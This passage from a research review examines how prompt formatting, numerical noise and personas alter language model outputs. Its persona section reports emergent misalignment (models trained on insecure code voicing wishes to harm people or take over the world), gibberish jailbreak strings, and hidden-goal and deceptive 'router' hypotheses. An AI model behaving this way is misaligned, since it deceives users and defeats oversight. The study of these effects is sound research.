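Suppose also that an extra space adds 0.2 to the gap. If the gap was −0.1, the probability of A rises from 47.5% to 52.5%, and at temperature zero the answer switches from B to A. If the gap was 5, the probability rises from 99.3% to 99.5% and the answer stays A.

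The same shift in scores can change many more answers from one model than from another if the first model's top scores are more often nearly tied. In a long answer, one changed token can also alter everything after it.

### A context as a temporary edit of the weights

Since the context reaches the feed-forward network only through attention, we can work out what change to the network's weights would have the same effect. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for this change.

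Let *x* be the token that the model is processing. *A*(*x*) is the output of attention without the context, *A*(*C*, *x*) is the output with the context *C*, and Δ*A* is the second minus the first. The feed-forward network starts by multiplying this output by a matrix of weights, *W*. With the context, the result is *W*·*A*(*x*) + *W*·Δ*A*. To get the same result without the context, we need a change to the weights, Δ*W*, such that

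(*W* + Δ*W*)·*A*(*x*) = *W*·*A*(*x*) + *W*·Δ*A*

Subtracting *W*·*A*(*x*) from both sides leaves Δ*W*·*A*(*x*) = *W*·Δ*A*. Many matrices satisfy this. As long as *A*(*x*) is not zero, the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

Δ*W* = (*W*·Δ*A*)·*A*(*x*)ᵀ / ‖*A*(*x*)‖²

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ‖*A*(*x*)‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *A*(*x*). We can check the formula by multiplying both sides by *A*(*x*). On the right, *A*(*x*)ᵀ·*A*(*x*) equals ‖*A*(*x*)‖², so the two cancel and leave *W*·Δ*A*, as required. A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of *rank one*, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. This is the simplest kind of change to a matrix, and it doesn't affect what *W* does to vectors perpendicular to *A*(*x*).

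For example, let *W* = [1 2] and *A*(*x*) = [1 0], and suppose the context changes the attention output to [1 1]. (The last two are columns, written as rows to save space.) Applying *W* gives 1 without the context and 1×1 + 2×1 = 3 with it. Here Δ*A* = [0 1], *W*·Δ*A* = 2 and ‖*A*(*x*)‖² = 1, so Δ*W* = 2 × [1 0] = [2 0]. Applying the altered weights, [3 2], to [1 0] also gives 3.

Real transformers need a further correction because a skip connection also adds the attention output to the feed-forward network's output. With that correction in every layer, the match extends to the whole model. Dherin and colleagues checked this on a ten-layer transformer they had trained on linear regression problems, and the layer outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

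*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to the designs of models such as Llama, Falcon and Gemma. In one test, the researchers asked Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and edited the weights instead. With 32-bit arithmetic, the edited model chose the same token as the original at every step. With less precise 16-bit arithmetic, their tokens matched 87.5% of the time, and every time once the researchers rearranged the calculation to reduce rounding errors.

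A context therefore acts like a temporary edit of the network. Two copies of a model in different contexts compute what two models with slightly different weights would compute in the same context. Nobody could tell from a single output token alone whether a prompt or an edit had produced it. In genetics, the equivalent would be an environment whose effect on an organism exactly matched that of a mutation.

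However, the match holds for only one token at a time. Suppose that a second token in the small case has an attention output of [0 1], which the same context also changes to [1 1]. The result with the context is again 3, but the altered weights [3 2] give 2, the same as the original weights. Changing the weights to [1 3] instead would give the right result for this token. The weights [3 3] would work for both tokens, but in general no single matrix works for every token a model might process. Dherin and colleagues looked for one edit that was approximately right for many tokens. Its error on new tokens shrank as they fitted it to more examples, up to 100, though this was in a one-layer model trained on linear regression.

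The formula also doesn't explain any particular behaviour, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of a model before training. To use it, a researcher must already know how the context changed the output of attention, so the formula can't predict, for example, whether a model will agree with a user who states a mistaken opinion.

Dherin and colleagues also show that adding the context one token at a time is equivalent to a series of weight edits with the same form as gradient descent, the method that trains models. They acknowledge that any series of additive changes can be written this way. Their better evidence comes from an experiment. They put worked examples in the prompt of a model trained on linear regression, and separately trained a copy on the same examples. The edits equivalent to the prompt closely matched the direction of the changes from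 training. It is much less clear that a system prompt or a persona affects a large model in this way. Goldwaser and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that a transformer runs such a learning algorithm.

### One set of weights for every computable function

In the extreme case, the prompt can determine the whole computation. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that there is a single transformer with fixed weights that can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. A computable function is one that a computer program could work out, given enough time and memory. Computer scientists call a system that can compute all such functions *Turing-complete*.

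The proof relies on a simple programming language whose programs work on two tapes of 0s and 1s. Its instructions move one cell left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current cell, or halt. The prompt contains the program, followed by its input. The transformer carries out one instruction at a time and writes down what it has done. This record becomes part of the context, so attention can use it to recover the state of the tapes and find the next instruction. The scheme needs only 23 different tokens.

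Even if fixed weights can do anything, it is still useful to ask what a trained model's weights tend to do. Qiu and colleagues designed their transformer by hand to execute programs and didn't train it on text. They also assumed exact arithmetic, a simplified form of attention and unlimited room for written steps. A trained model has none of these, and their proof doesn't show that its weights would follow arbitrary programs in the same way.

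Even the transformer in the proof behaves very regularly, since it always runs the program it receives. The proof shows that a suitable prompt exists for each function, but not that anyone is likely to write it. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, yet we can predict fairly well what most laptops will do because we know what software people install. Similarly, a trained model could behave consistently across nearly all the prompts people write, even if some strange prompt could make it do almost anything.

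The theorem implies that we cannot show a model is harmless in every context merely from the fact that it is a transformer with fixed weights. Any such guarantee would have to depend on the particular weights.

### Sampling and numerical noise

Outputs can also differ when the context is the same. The most familiar reason is the random sampling of tokens at any temperature above zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this from variation in the arithmetic. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, makes the random draws repeat, but the probabilities may still vary slightly from run to run.

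The arithmetic varies because computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the software divides up the sums in a model's calculations differently depending on the size of the batch. The number of users at that moment can therefore change the last digits of the model's scores, even though other users' text never enters its context. A common explanation for such differences is that many processors work on a sum at once and finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that this is not the main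 cause. A model's calculations normally add numbers in the same order whenever the batch is the same. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the small differences build up from layer to layer and token to token until they affect the output.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in naming Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, so this near tie was harmless, but the answers diverged after it.

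When the laboratory used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This fix made the model slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that the programs companies use to serve models have begun to adopt this approach. The paper also cites evidence that the type and number of chips, and the precision of the arithmetic, can change reasoning models' answers at temperature zero.

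Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the noise in the probabilities themselves. They ran prompts 50 times on four models and four kinds of chip, and compared the runs only up to the point where the texts diverged. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but probabilities near 0 or 1 barely moved and mid-range ones moved much more, for the same reason that an extra space matters most in a near tie. Larger batches increased the noise, but model size made little difference.

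Fu and colleagues also point out that numerical noise, unlike temperature, can change which token is most likely. This is why the noise affects answers even at temperature zero.

Noise and small changes to a prompt therefore tend to switch the same answers, the ones that were nearly tied. If a researcher adds a space, runs each version once at temperature zero and gets a different answer, she can't tell whether the space or numerical noise caused the change. To find out, she can run each version many times, ideally with different batch sizes, and compare the average gap between the scores. A real effect of the space will persist in the average, while numerical noise should mostly cancel out. Rounding is also a poor explanation for very large effects, such as the 76-point difference between prompt layouts that Sclar and colleagues found, because it doesn't consistently favour right or wrong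 answers.

Software that fixes the order of addition removes this noise but not the near ties. The Qwen3 model would then name the same birthplace every time it received the same prompt, but an extra space in the prompt might still change the answer.

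## Formatting and wording

In 2023, researchers testing language models usually wrote one prompt for each task and reported one score. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) examined how much that score depended on the prompt's layout when the instructions and worked examples stayed the same. The models in the study are now several generations old, but researchers still use its method and disagree about what the results mean.

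### FormatSpread

The tool FormatSpread treats a prompt as a series of fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. FormatSpread can change the separator, the capitalisation of the descriptor, and whatever comes between fields, such as a line break. In multiple-choice questions it can also relabel the options, for example from (A) and (B) to [1] and [2]. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, so "Passage: … Answer: …" is equivalent to "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …", but not to "Text: … Answer: …", which uses a different descriptor. Extra rules exclude layouts that nobody would write.

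The *spread* is the accuracy of the best format minus the accuracy of the worst. Measuring it exactly for a single task with 320 formats and 1,000 questions would require 320,000 answers. FormatSpread estimates it with fewer. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the possible accuracy, which narrows as results come in. In each round, it draws one value at random from every distribution, then tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions. This method, called Thompson sampling, tests promising formats most often but still gives those with few results a chance. FormatSpread uses half of its answers to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 51,200 answers, it came within 1 percentage point of the true spread, while dividing the answers equally among the formats came within 4.

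Sclar and colleagues used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, far below LLaMA-2-13B's maximum of 76. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 across 320 formats. Size did not solve the problem, as a compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17 points and a maximum of 88, also across 320 formats.

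The effects were also hard to predict. When the researchers changed a format in two successive steps, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, the rate expected by chance. Someone who adjusts a prompt one detail at a time therefore can't expect to get steadily closer to the best format.

### Evidence of interaction

A large spread across formats could still come from context alone. If it did, the formats would rank in the same order for every model, and researchers could agree to avoid the bad ones.

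Sclar and colleagues found almost no agreement between models' rankings of prompt formats. They took pairs of formats and checked whether the one that was worse for one model was also worse for another. It was in 57% of pairs for LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, 56% for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, and 61% for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. A pure context effect would give 100%, and unrelated rankings would give 50%. The models' reaction norms therefore cross, which is direct evidence of interaction between weights and context.

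Sampling error explains only part of the disagreement, since two formats that are about equally good will often come out in the wrong order. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Giving two models the same prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the prompt may suit one of them better.

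### Scoring as a source of sensitivity

The format can also affect how answers are scored. Sclar and colleagues used two scoring methods. Probability ranking selects the valid answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model would have written something else. Prefix matching has the model generate text and checks whether it begins with the correct answer.

One of their tasks was to classify passages by the type of stereotype involved: gender, profession, race or religion. Under probability ranking, accuracy was 4% with colons after "passage" and "answer" and 83% without them. Under prefix matching, it was 61% with the colons and 33% without them. The two scoring methods give opposite results, so it is hard to say that either format makes the model better at the task.

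Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, which GPT-4o paraphrased from the original prompts. The templates differed in the wording of the instructions, the option labels and the request for an answer. They first scored the answers conventionally, using probabilities for multiple-choice questions and matching rules for open ones. They then showed another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, each full answer with the question and the correct answer, and asked whether the two answers meant the same thing.

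On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, conventional scoring put the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 anywhere from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a remaining range of 17 points, but twelve scores with that standard deviation cannot differ by more than about 2.5, so this is probably a misplaced decimal point.)

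The order of the models also became more stable. A rank correlation is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, though with four models a single swap between neighbours lowers a correlation from 1 to 0.8. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, it was 0.96 with both methods because the conventional scoring already used algebra software to recognise equivalent answers. This suggests that good rules can work as well as a judge.

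A lenient judge could hide real differences, so Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge analysis with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and got nearly identical results. They also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates, and these marks agreed closely with Gemini's. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong across the templates.

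The human check supports the claim that average accuracy is stable, but individual answers were less stable. For 27% of questions overall, and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template. The average can stay stable because some answers become right while others become wrong.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) contains a clear scoring error. In one test, a misleading hint in the prompt seemed to reduce accuracy from 38.5% to zero, but all 800 answers were correct. The prompt had asked for a citation, the scoring program treated the citation as part of the answer, and the hint changed how often the citation appeared.

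The scoring method more sensitive to formatting varies between studies. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 9B, which had appeared very unstable under probability scoring in Hua and colleagues' tests. Across 52 tasks, the average standard deviation of its accuracy between formats was about 1.5 points under probability ranking, but 16 points when its written answer had to match the correct one exactly. Their prompts included two worked examples, which may have made the probabilities more reliable by showing the model what an answer looks like.

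Measured prompt sensitivity also depends on where in the output the answer is scored. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked six models questions in five wordings and measured how much the accuracy gap between each pair of models varied across wordings. On questions about networks of nodes and links, the gap typically varied by 25 points when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the start of the response, but by only 5 when they added "ANSWER:" after the prompt and compared the probabilities there. The same change made almost no difference on questions about molecules and music.

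Some formatting effects persist when the scoring method changes. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) examines the chat template, the hidden markers that indicate to a model where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Using the wrong template lowered scores by 4.8 points on multiple-choice questions and by 5.8 points when the model answered in its own words.

### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

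An answer can lose marks because it is wrong or because the scoring program cannot find it. If unreadable answers count as wrong, then

*accuracy = share of answers that are readable × accuracy among readable answers*

and a change of format can affect either factor. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured the first factor separately. Four models answered questions from seven benchmarks in five formats: a plain request, a request for JSON (a standard format for passing data between programs), labelled fields with and without special delimiters, and a request for reasoning followed by an answer. The Format Sensitivity Index is the difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst formats. A companion index does the same for the share of readable answers.

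| Model | Range of accuracy (points) | Range of readable answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55 | 74 |
| Mistral-7B | 22 | 28 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

When told to answer in JSON without a code fence, the row of backquotes that marks the start of a block of code, Phi-4 still began 85% of its responses with one. The scoring program could read fewer than 3% of Phi-4's answers, and the model's measured accuracy was below 1%. Across all models, tasks and formats, accuracy rose by about 8 points for each 10-point rise in the share of readable answers, roughly as expected if most of the unreadable answers were correct.

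Mehta's experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because it cut off every response after 24 tokens, or about one sentence, which leaves little room for a model to reason before answering. The effect can be small when nearly every answer is readable, as with Qwen-2.5-72B, whose five scores spanned only 2.4 points. Part of that range is chance, since noisy scores would differ even if the format didn't matter.

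Whether an unreadable answer should count as a failure depends on the use. A person would ignore Phi-4's code fence, so an accuracy below 1% doesn't measure what the model knows. But software that requires pure JSON may stop working when it receives a code fence, and the model did fail to follow an explicit instruction. A company building such software would be right to count these answers as failures and to choose Qwen-2.5-72B over Phi-4 because of them.

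### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes. Some affected individual words, such as typos, missing common words, and extra spaces. Others added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at both ends of the prompt. A third group added text, such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and a fourth used paraphrases by GPT-4o. All were meant to preserve the correct answer. The researchers used GPT-5 to check 2,400 examples of the four riskiest changes, and it found only five that altered or removed essential information.

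For each model, Brittlebench divides the variance in correctness into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = Var_*D*(E_*P*[*Y* | *D*]) + E_*D*[Var_*P*(*Y* | *D*)]

*Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* is the question, and *P* is the version of the prompt. The first term is the variance across questions of each question's average result over all versions. It is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second term is the variance between versions of the same question, averaged over the questions. The *brittleness score* is the second term's share of the total, after summing each term across the benchmarks.

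Suppose a test has two questions, each in four versions. The model gets the first question right every time and the second right in only two versions. Its overall accuracy is 75%, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The two questions average 1 and 0.5, so the variance between questions is 0.0625. The variance between versions is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.125. The brittleness score is 0.125 / 0.1875, or 67%.

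A model can have a high brittleness score even if it rarely gives wrong answers. If a model answers 100 questions in ten versions each, and gets one version wrong on each of ten questions, it is right 99% of the time. Its brittleness score is still 91%, because its mistakes are all on questions it usually answers correctly.

In most of the open-weight models, changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variance. The share was lower for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but still above a quarter. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so these figures are upper bounds that include any sampling or numerical noise.

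The brittleness score describes one model at a time, so it cannot distinguish a change that harms every model equally from one that harms only some. Rankings provide better evidence of interaction. A single type of change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though some of these were probably swaps between models with almost the same accuracy. Spaces around punctuation left the order mostly intact, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 to the original, while line breaks at both ends of the prompt lowered the correlation to 0.63.

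The table shows how many points each model lost under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The figures in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to words and spacing | 6.5 (4.2–10.1) | 9.3 (4.1–17.2) | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding at both ends | 1.9 (0.2–4.8) | 0.8 (0–10.9) | 16.5 | 21.6 |
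| Added text | 1.6 (0.3–4.5) | 4.8 (0.6–11.6) | 1.0 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 (0–1.5) | 5.7 (0.7–12.4) | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Padding lowers the scores of the two commercial models much less than those of the two small open-weight models, but errors within words lower them nearly as much. However, the default settings put typos in about half of all words, far more than most people would make. Inserting up to ten spaces at random points in the text harmed Claude Opus 4.5's score the most. Adding spaces around punctuation, a much more common irregularity, lowered it by only 0.2 points.

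Oddly, GPT-5 lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points under almost every change. The exceptions were padding, which barely affected it, and typos and missing words, which lowered its score more. Even spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.7 points, though they had little effect on most other models. GPT-5 may have memorised some of the questions in their original form, but that wouldn't explain why it also lost about 4 points when the researchers only added a persona or an emotional appeal to the prompt. Another possible explanation is a difference in how the researchers ran the tests. They used GPT-5's minimal reasoning setting, so these results may not apply to the way many people use it.

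### Reconciling the two studies

Hua and colleagues conclude that models are mostly robust, while Romanou and colleagues conclude that they are brittle. Much of this disagreement arises because they changed different things. Hua and colleagues used fluent templates with no typos or stray characters. The nearest equivalent in Romanou and colleagues' Brittlebench is paraphrasing. When the prompt contained no worked examples, seven of the eight main models, all but GPT-5, lost at most 1.2 points from paraphrasing. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in both studies, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a model's paraphrases may be easier for other models because the language is more standard. Neither study therefore shows how well models handle the full variety of human phrasing.

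The studies also measure different things. Hua and colleagues mainly report average accuracy, which stays the same if one answer improves and another gets worse. Brittlebench counts both changes as variance. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that such cancellation is common. On average, 54% of the variability in results on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example, and one phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every example. A model can therefore have a stable average and still give a user a different answer when she rewords her question.

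Scoring may still inflate some of Brittlebench's figures. Its scoring program accepts an answer only inside a particular pair of tags. When the prompt included worked examples, adding quotation marks at both ends reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33% to 11%. Random guessing would score higher on these tests, which mostly have four or five options, so the program probably couldn't read many of the model's answers. In HumanEval, a programming test, changes to words reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to 1% because the model copied the broken words into its code. The reasoning behind the code was often sound, but a programmer would still have received a program that didn't run.

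### Later models

Larger and newer models seem less sensitive to layout. Seleznyov and colleagues tested ten tasks with the same kinds of format changes as FormatSpread. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On some tasks, the two larger models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points.

More recent models can still fail badly because of the prompt. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 on legal classification tasks, using the LegalBench benchmark's standard prompts, which include worked examples. On five of the tasks, both Claude models scored above 87%, while GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67%. On one task, GPT-5.4 scored 93% when given a simpler prompt without examples. A law firm that tested it only with the standard prompt would have wrongly concluded that it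 couldn't do the task.

*Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) measured how open-ended answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed when the prompt's politeness, punctuation, length or sentence form was altered. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the maximum), the wording of the answers changed by 0.31 to 0.51, but their meaning by only 0.06 to 0.12. The study didn't measure whether the answers were correct, and it used only 16 prompts from each of six datasets. It also didn't compare these changes with those between repeated runs of the same prompt, so some of them may be numerical noise.

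When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned in writing before answering, the average loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces fell only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4. These changes to the prompt also made the reasoning less coherent and complete, according to a model that graded it, which may be why reasoning helped so little.

The wording of a prompt can also affect whether a model uses the tools it has. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave models a program that could answer questions about molecules. In one case, Qwen3-8B used the program and answered correctly under four wordings, but under the fifth it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. Across all pairs of models, the accuracy gap between the two models typically varied by 17 points across wordings when the models had to decide whether to use the program, and by 2 points when the prompt already contained its output. The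 researchers no longer detected this extra sensitivity on the molecule questions in the three model families they tested with the models' own built-in format for using tools.

*MemToC* (2026) examined cases where a tool's output contradicts what a model would otherwise answer. How often a model kept its own answer varied by 7 to 15 points across three phrasings of the question, about as much as it varied between models. Of all the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept its own answer most often under one phrasing and least often under another.

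None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. They also mostly measure accuracy on questions with known answers, which does not reliably predict other behaviour. The section on task framing and stated values covers the rewording of tests for honesty and sycophancy.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to test several formats and report the range of scores, as Sclar and colleagues recommend. They add that one format is enough for a developer whose product will always use it. Mehta recommends also reporting the share of readable answers, which would have exposed the problem with Phi-4 immediately. Another easy safeguard is to read a sample of the answers marked wrong. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* discovered its citation problem this way.

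Ranges are hard to compare between studies because they tend to grow with the number of formats tested. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from ten formats to twenty would widen the range by at least 5 points in about 17% of tasks. An average and standard deviation over randomly chosen formats don't have this problem and are more useful for predicting ordinary performance, while the worst result matters more to someone who wants to rule out a dangerous failure. For comparing two models, the gap between them under each wording is the most informative figure, since their separate ranges don't show whether both models do well with the same wordings.

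Other methods try to reduce the sensitivity itself. Seleznyov and colleagues tested batch calibration, which corrects for a format that makes one answer more likely on every question. It averages each answer's log probability over a batch of questions and subtracts that average from the answer's log probability on each question. This significantly reduced the spread in six of eight small models and raised average accuracy in all eight. But the method assumes that the possible answers are about equally common. When the researchers made 90% of the correct answers the same, it lost more accuracy than any of the alternatives.

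Batch calibration also needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide. An alternative is to ask the same question in several formats and take the most common answer. This reduced the average spread from 3.2 points to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with no loss of accuracy. The drawback is that a vote among five formats requires five answers per question.

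Training on varied prompts to reduce this sensitivity has had mixed results. Seleznyov and colleagues trained eight models on examples in several formats, using a method that adds a small number of new weights. Accuracy rose considerably, but the spread between formats fell significantly in only one model. Sadrieh's work suggests a reason. Each training example pushes a model's weights up or down, and for 57% of the weights, at least two phrasings of the same task pushed in opposite directions. Averaging the pushes, as ordinary training does, cancelled about a fifth of their total size.

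Sadrieh developed two training methods that find the direction in which most phrasings of an example would change each weight, then average only the updates in that direction. When training could change all of a model's weights, the methods nearly halved the variance between phrasings of the same example, with little loss of accuracy.

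## Personas and system prompts

Unlike a stray space, a persona is meant to change a model's answers. A system prompt that begins "You are a tax accountant" should change what the model talks about and how. It may also change things nobody requested, such as how many facts the model gets right, which requests it refuses and even what it treats as true.

### The persona selection model

Much recent work on personas builds on the *persona selection model*, which three Anthropic researchers described in February 2026. Their paper, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), compares a language model to an author. Suppose that in a story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To predict what David does next, the model has to represent what he wants and knows. Pre-training, the first stage of training, covers so many novels, speeches and forum arguments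 that the model learns to simulate many characters. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the best way to predict a chat model's behaviour is to ask what the Assistant, as the model portrays it, would do.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the idea is original. They credit Andreas (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), Hubinger and colleagues (2023), Shanahan and colleagues (2023), Byrnes (2024) and the blogger nostalgebraist (2025).

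Post-training does not delete the other characters, so a prompt can still bring them out. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines how strongly a model expresses a persona as

*E*(*θ*, *c*, *x*) = the average of *s*(*x*, *y*) over the answers *y* that the model might give

where *θ* is the weights, *c* the system prompt, *x* the user's question, and *s* a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly an answer expresses the persona. For a pirate, *E* may be close to 0 under the default prompt and close to 1 when the system prompt requests a pirate. Keeping *θ* fixed and varying *c* gives the model's reaction norm for talking like a pirate.

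*Emergent misalignment* is striking evidence for the theory. When researchers train a model to write code with security flaws, it also starts to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, although the code has no obvious connection to either. Marks and colleagues explain that the training changes which character the model portrays, because someone who slips flaws into code is more likely to be malicious. This also explains why a remedy called inoculation prompting works. If the training prompts request insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the model does not become broadly misaligned, even though the training code is essentially the same. In a similar experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names also began to say that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might.

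Chat models also describe themselves in ways that make more sense for a character than for a computer program. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a reference to its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded either answer.

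The third kind of evidence comes from activations, the vectors that a model computes as it processes each token. Marks and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found directions in these vectors for traits such as sycophancy. Adding one of these "persona vectors" to the activations produces the trait, and both system prompts and further training move the activations along the same directions. This fits the earlier result that a context acts like a temporary edit of the weights, and it connects the edit to a particular behaviour. However, Marks and colleagues warn that representations from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is.

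### Odd mistakes and hidden goals

Chat models sometimes behave very unlike a human character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, began its answer by stating that the equation was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Researchers can also find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests, though nobody would expect such strings to persuade a helpful assistant.

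Marks and colleagues reply that an author can portray a character badly. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know any better. This explanation is plausible for slips in arithmetic, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because humanlike behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour can be attributed to poor portrayal.

Researchers also disagree about whether anything besides the persona has goals. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has its own alien goals and plays the Assistant only to serve them. On the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates.

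An intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple mechanism that switches between characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has. Suppose a developer trains a knowledgeable model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray a character who lies, or it could switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. That character would be sincere, but the system as a whole would still deceive the user.

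The evidence is mixed on whether a language model is a neutral simulator of personas or a hidden agent with its own goals. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat markers, it continued with metadata, as if the request were a line in a computer file. A hidden agent would presumably behave more consistently outside a chat. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not neutral when simulating a user. Researchers had it continue a user's message in which a coin flip decided between a task the Assistant likes, a question about dice, and one it dislikes, a plan to poison a city's water. It continued with the outcome for the dice question 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the pre-trained version typically gave each outcome about 50%.

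The Assistant's preferences therefore affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues think that either view can accommodate this, the operating system view by supposing that the Assistant's traits leak into other characters. They are unsure which view is right, and expect that much larger amounts of post-training could give models goals outside any persona. (Whether a persona is the kind of thing that can have dispositions is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

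### Finding the Assistant in the activations

If a model has a default character, researchers should be able to find it in the model's activations. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) locates it in three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues began with a list of 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each with the help of another model. They also wrote 240 questions whose answers should depend on character, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Combining every prompt with every question gave 1,200 answers per role. An AI judge then sorted the answers by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers discarded the last group. To compute *role vectors*, they averaged the activations in a middle layer over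 all the tokens of the remaining answers, keeping full and partial role-play separate.

Next, they used principal component analysis on the role vectors. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each model had at least 377 role vectors, but between 4 and 19 directions were enough to explain 70% of their variance.

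The first direction was nearly the same in all three models. At one end were characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan, and at the other were the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant. When the models answered the same questions without a role, their activations fell almost at the consultant's end, 3% of the range from the extreme. On the other leading directions, the default was somewhere in the middle. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the *Assistant Axis* directly:

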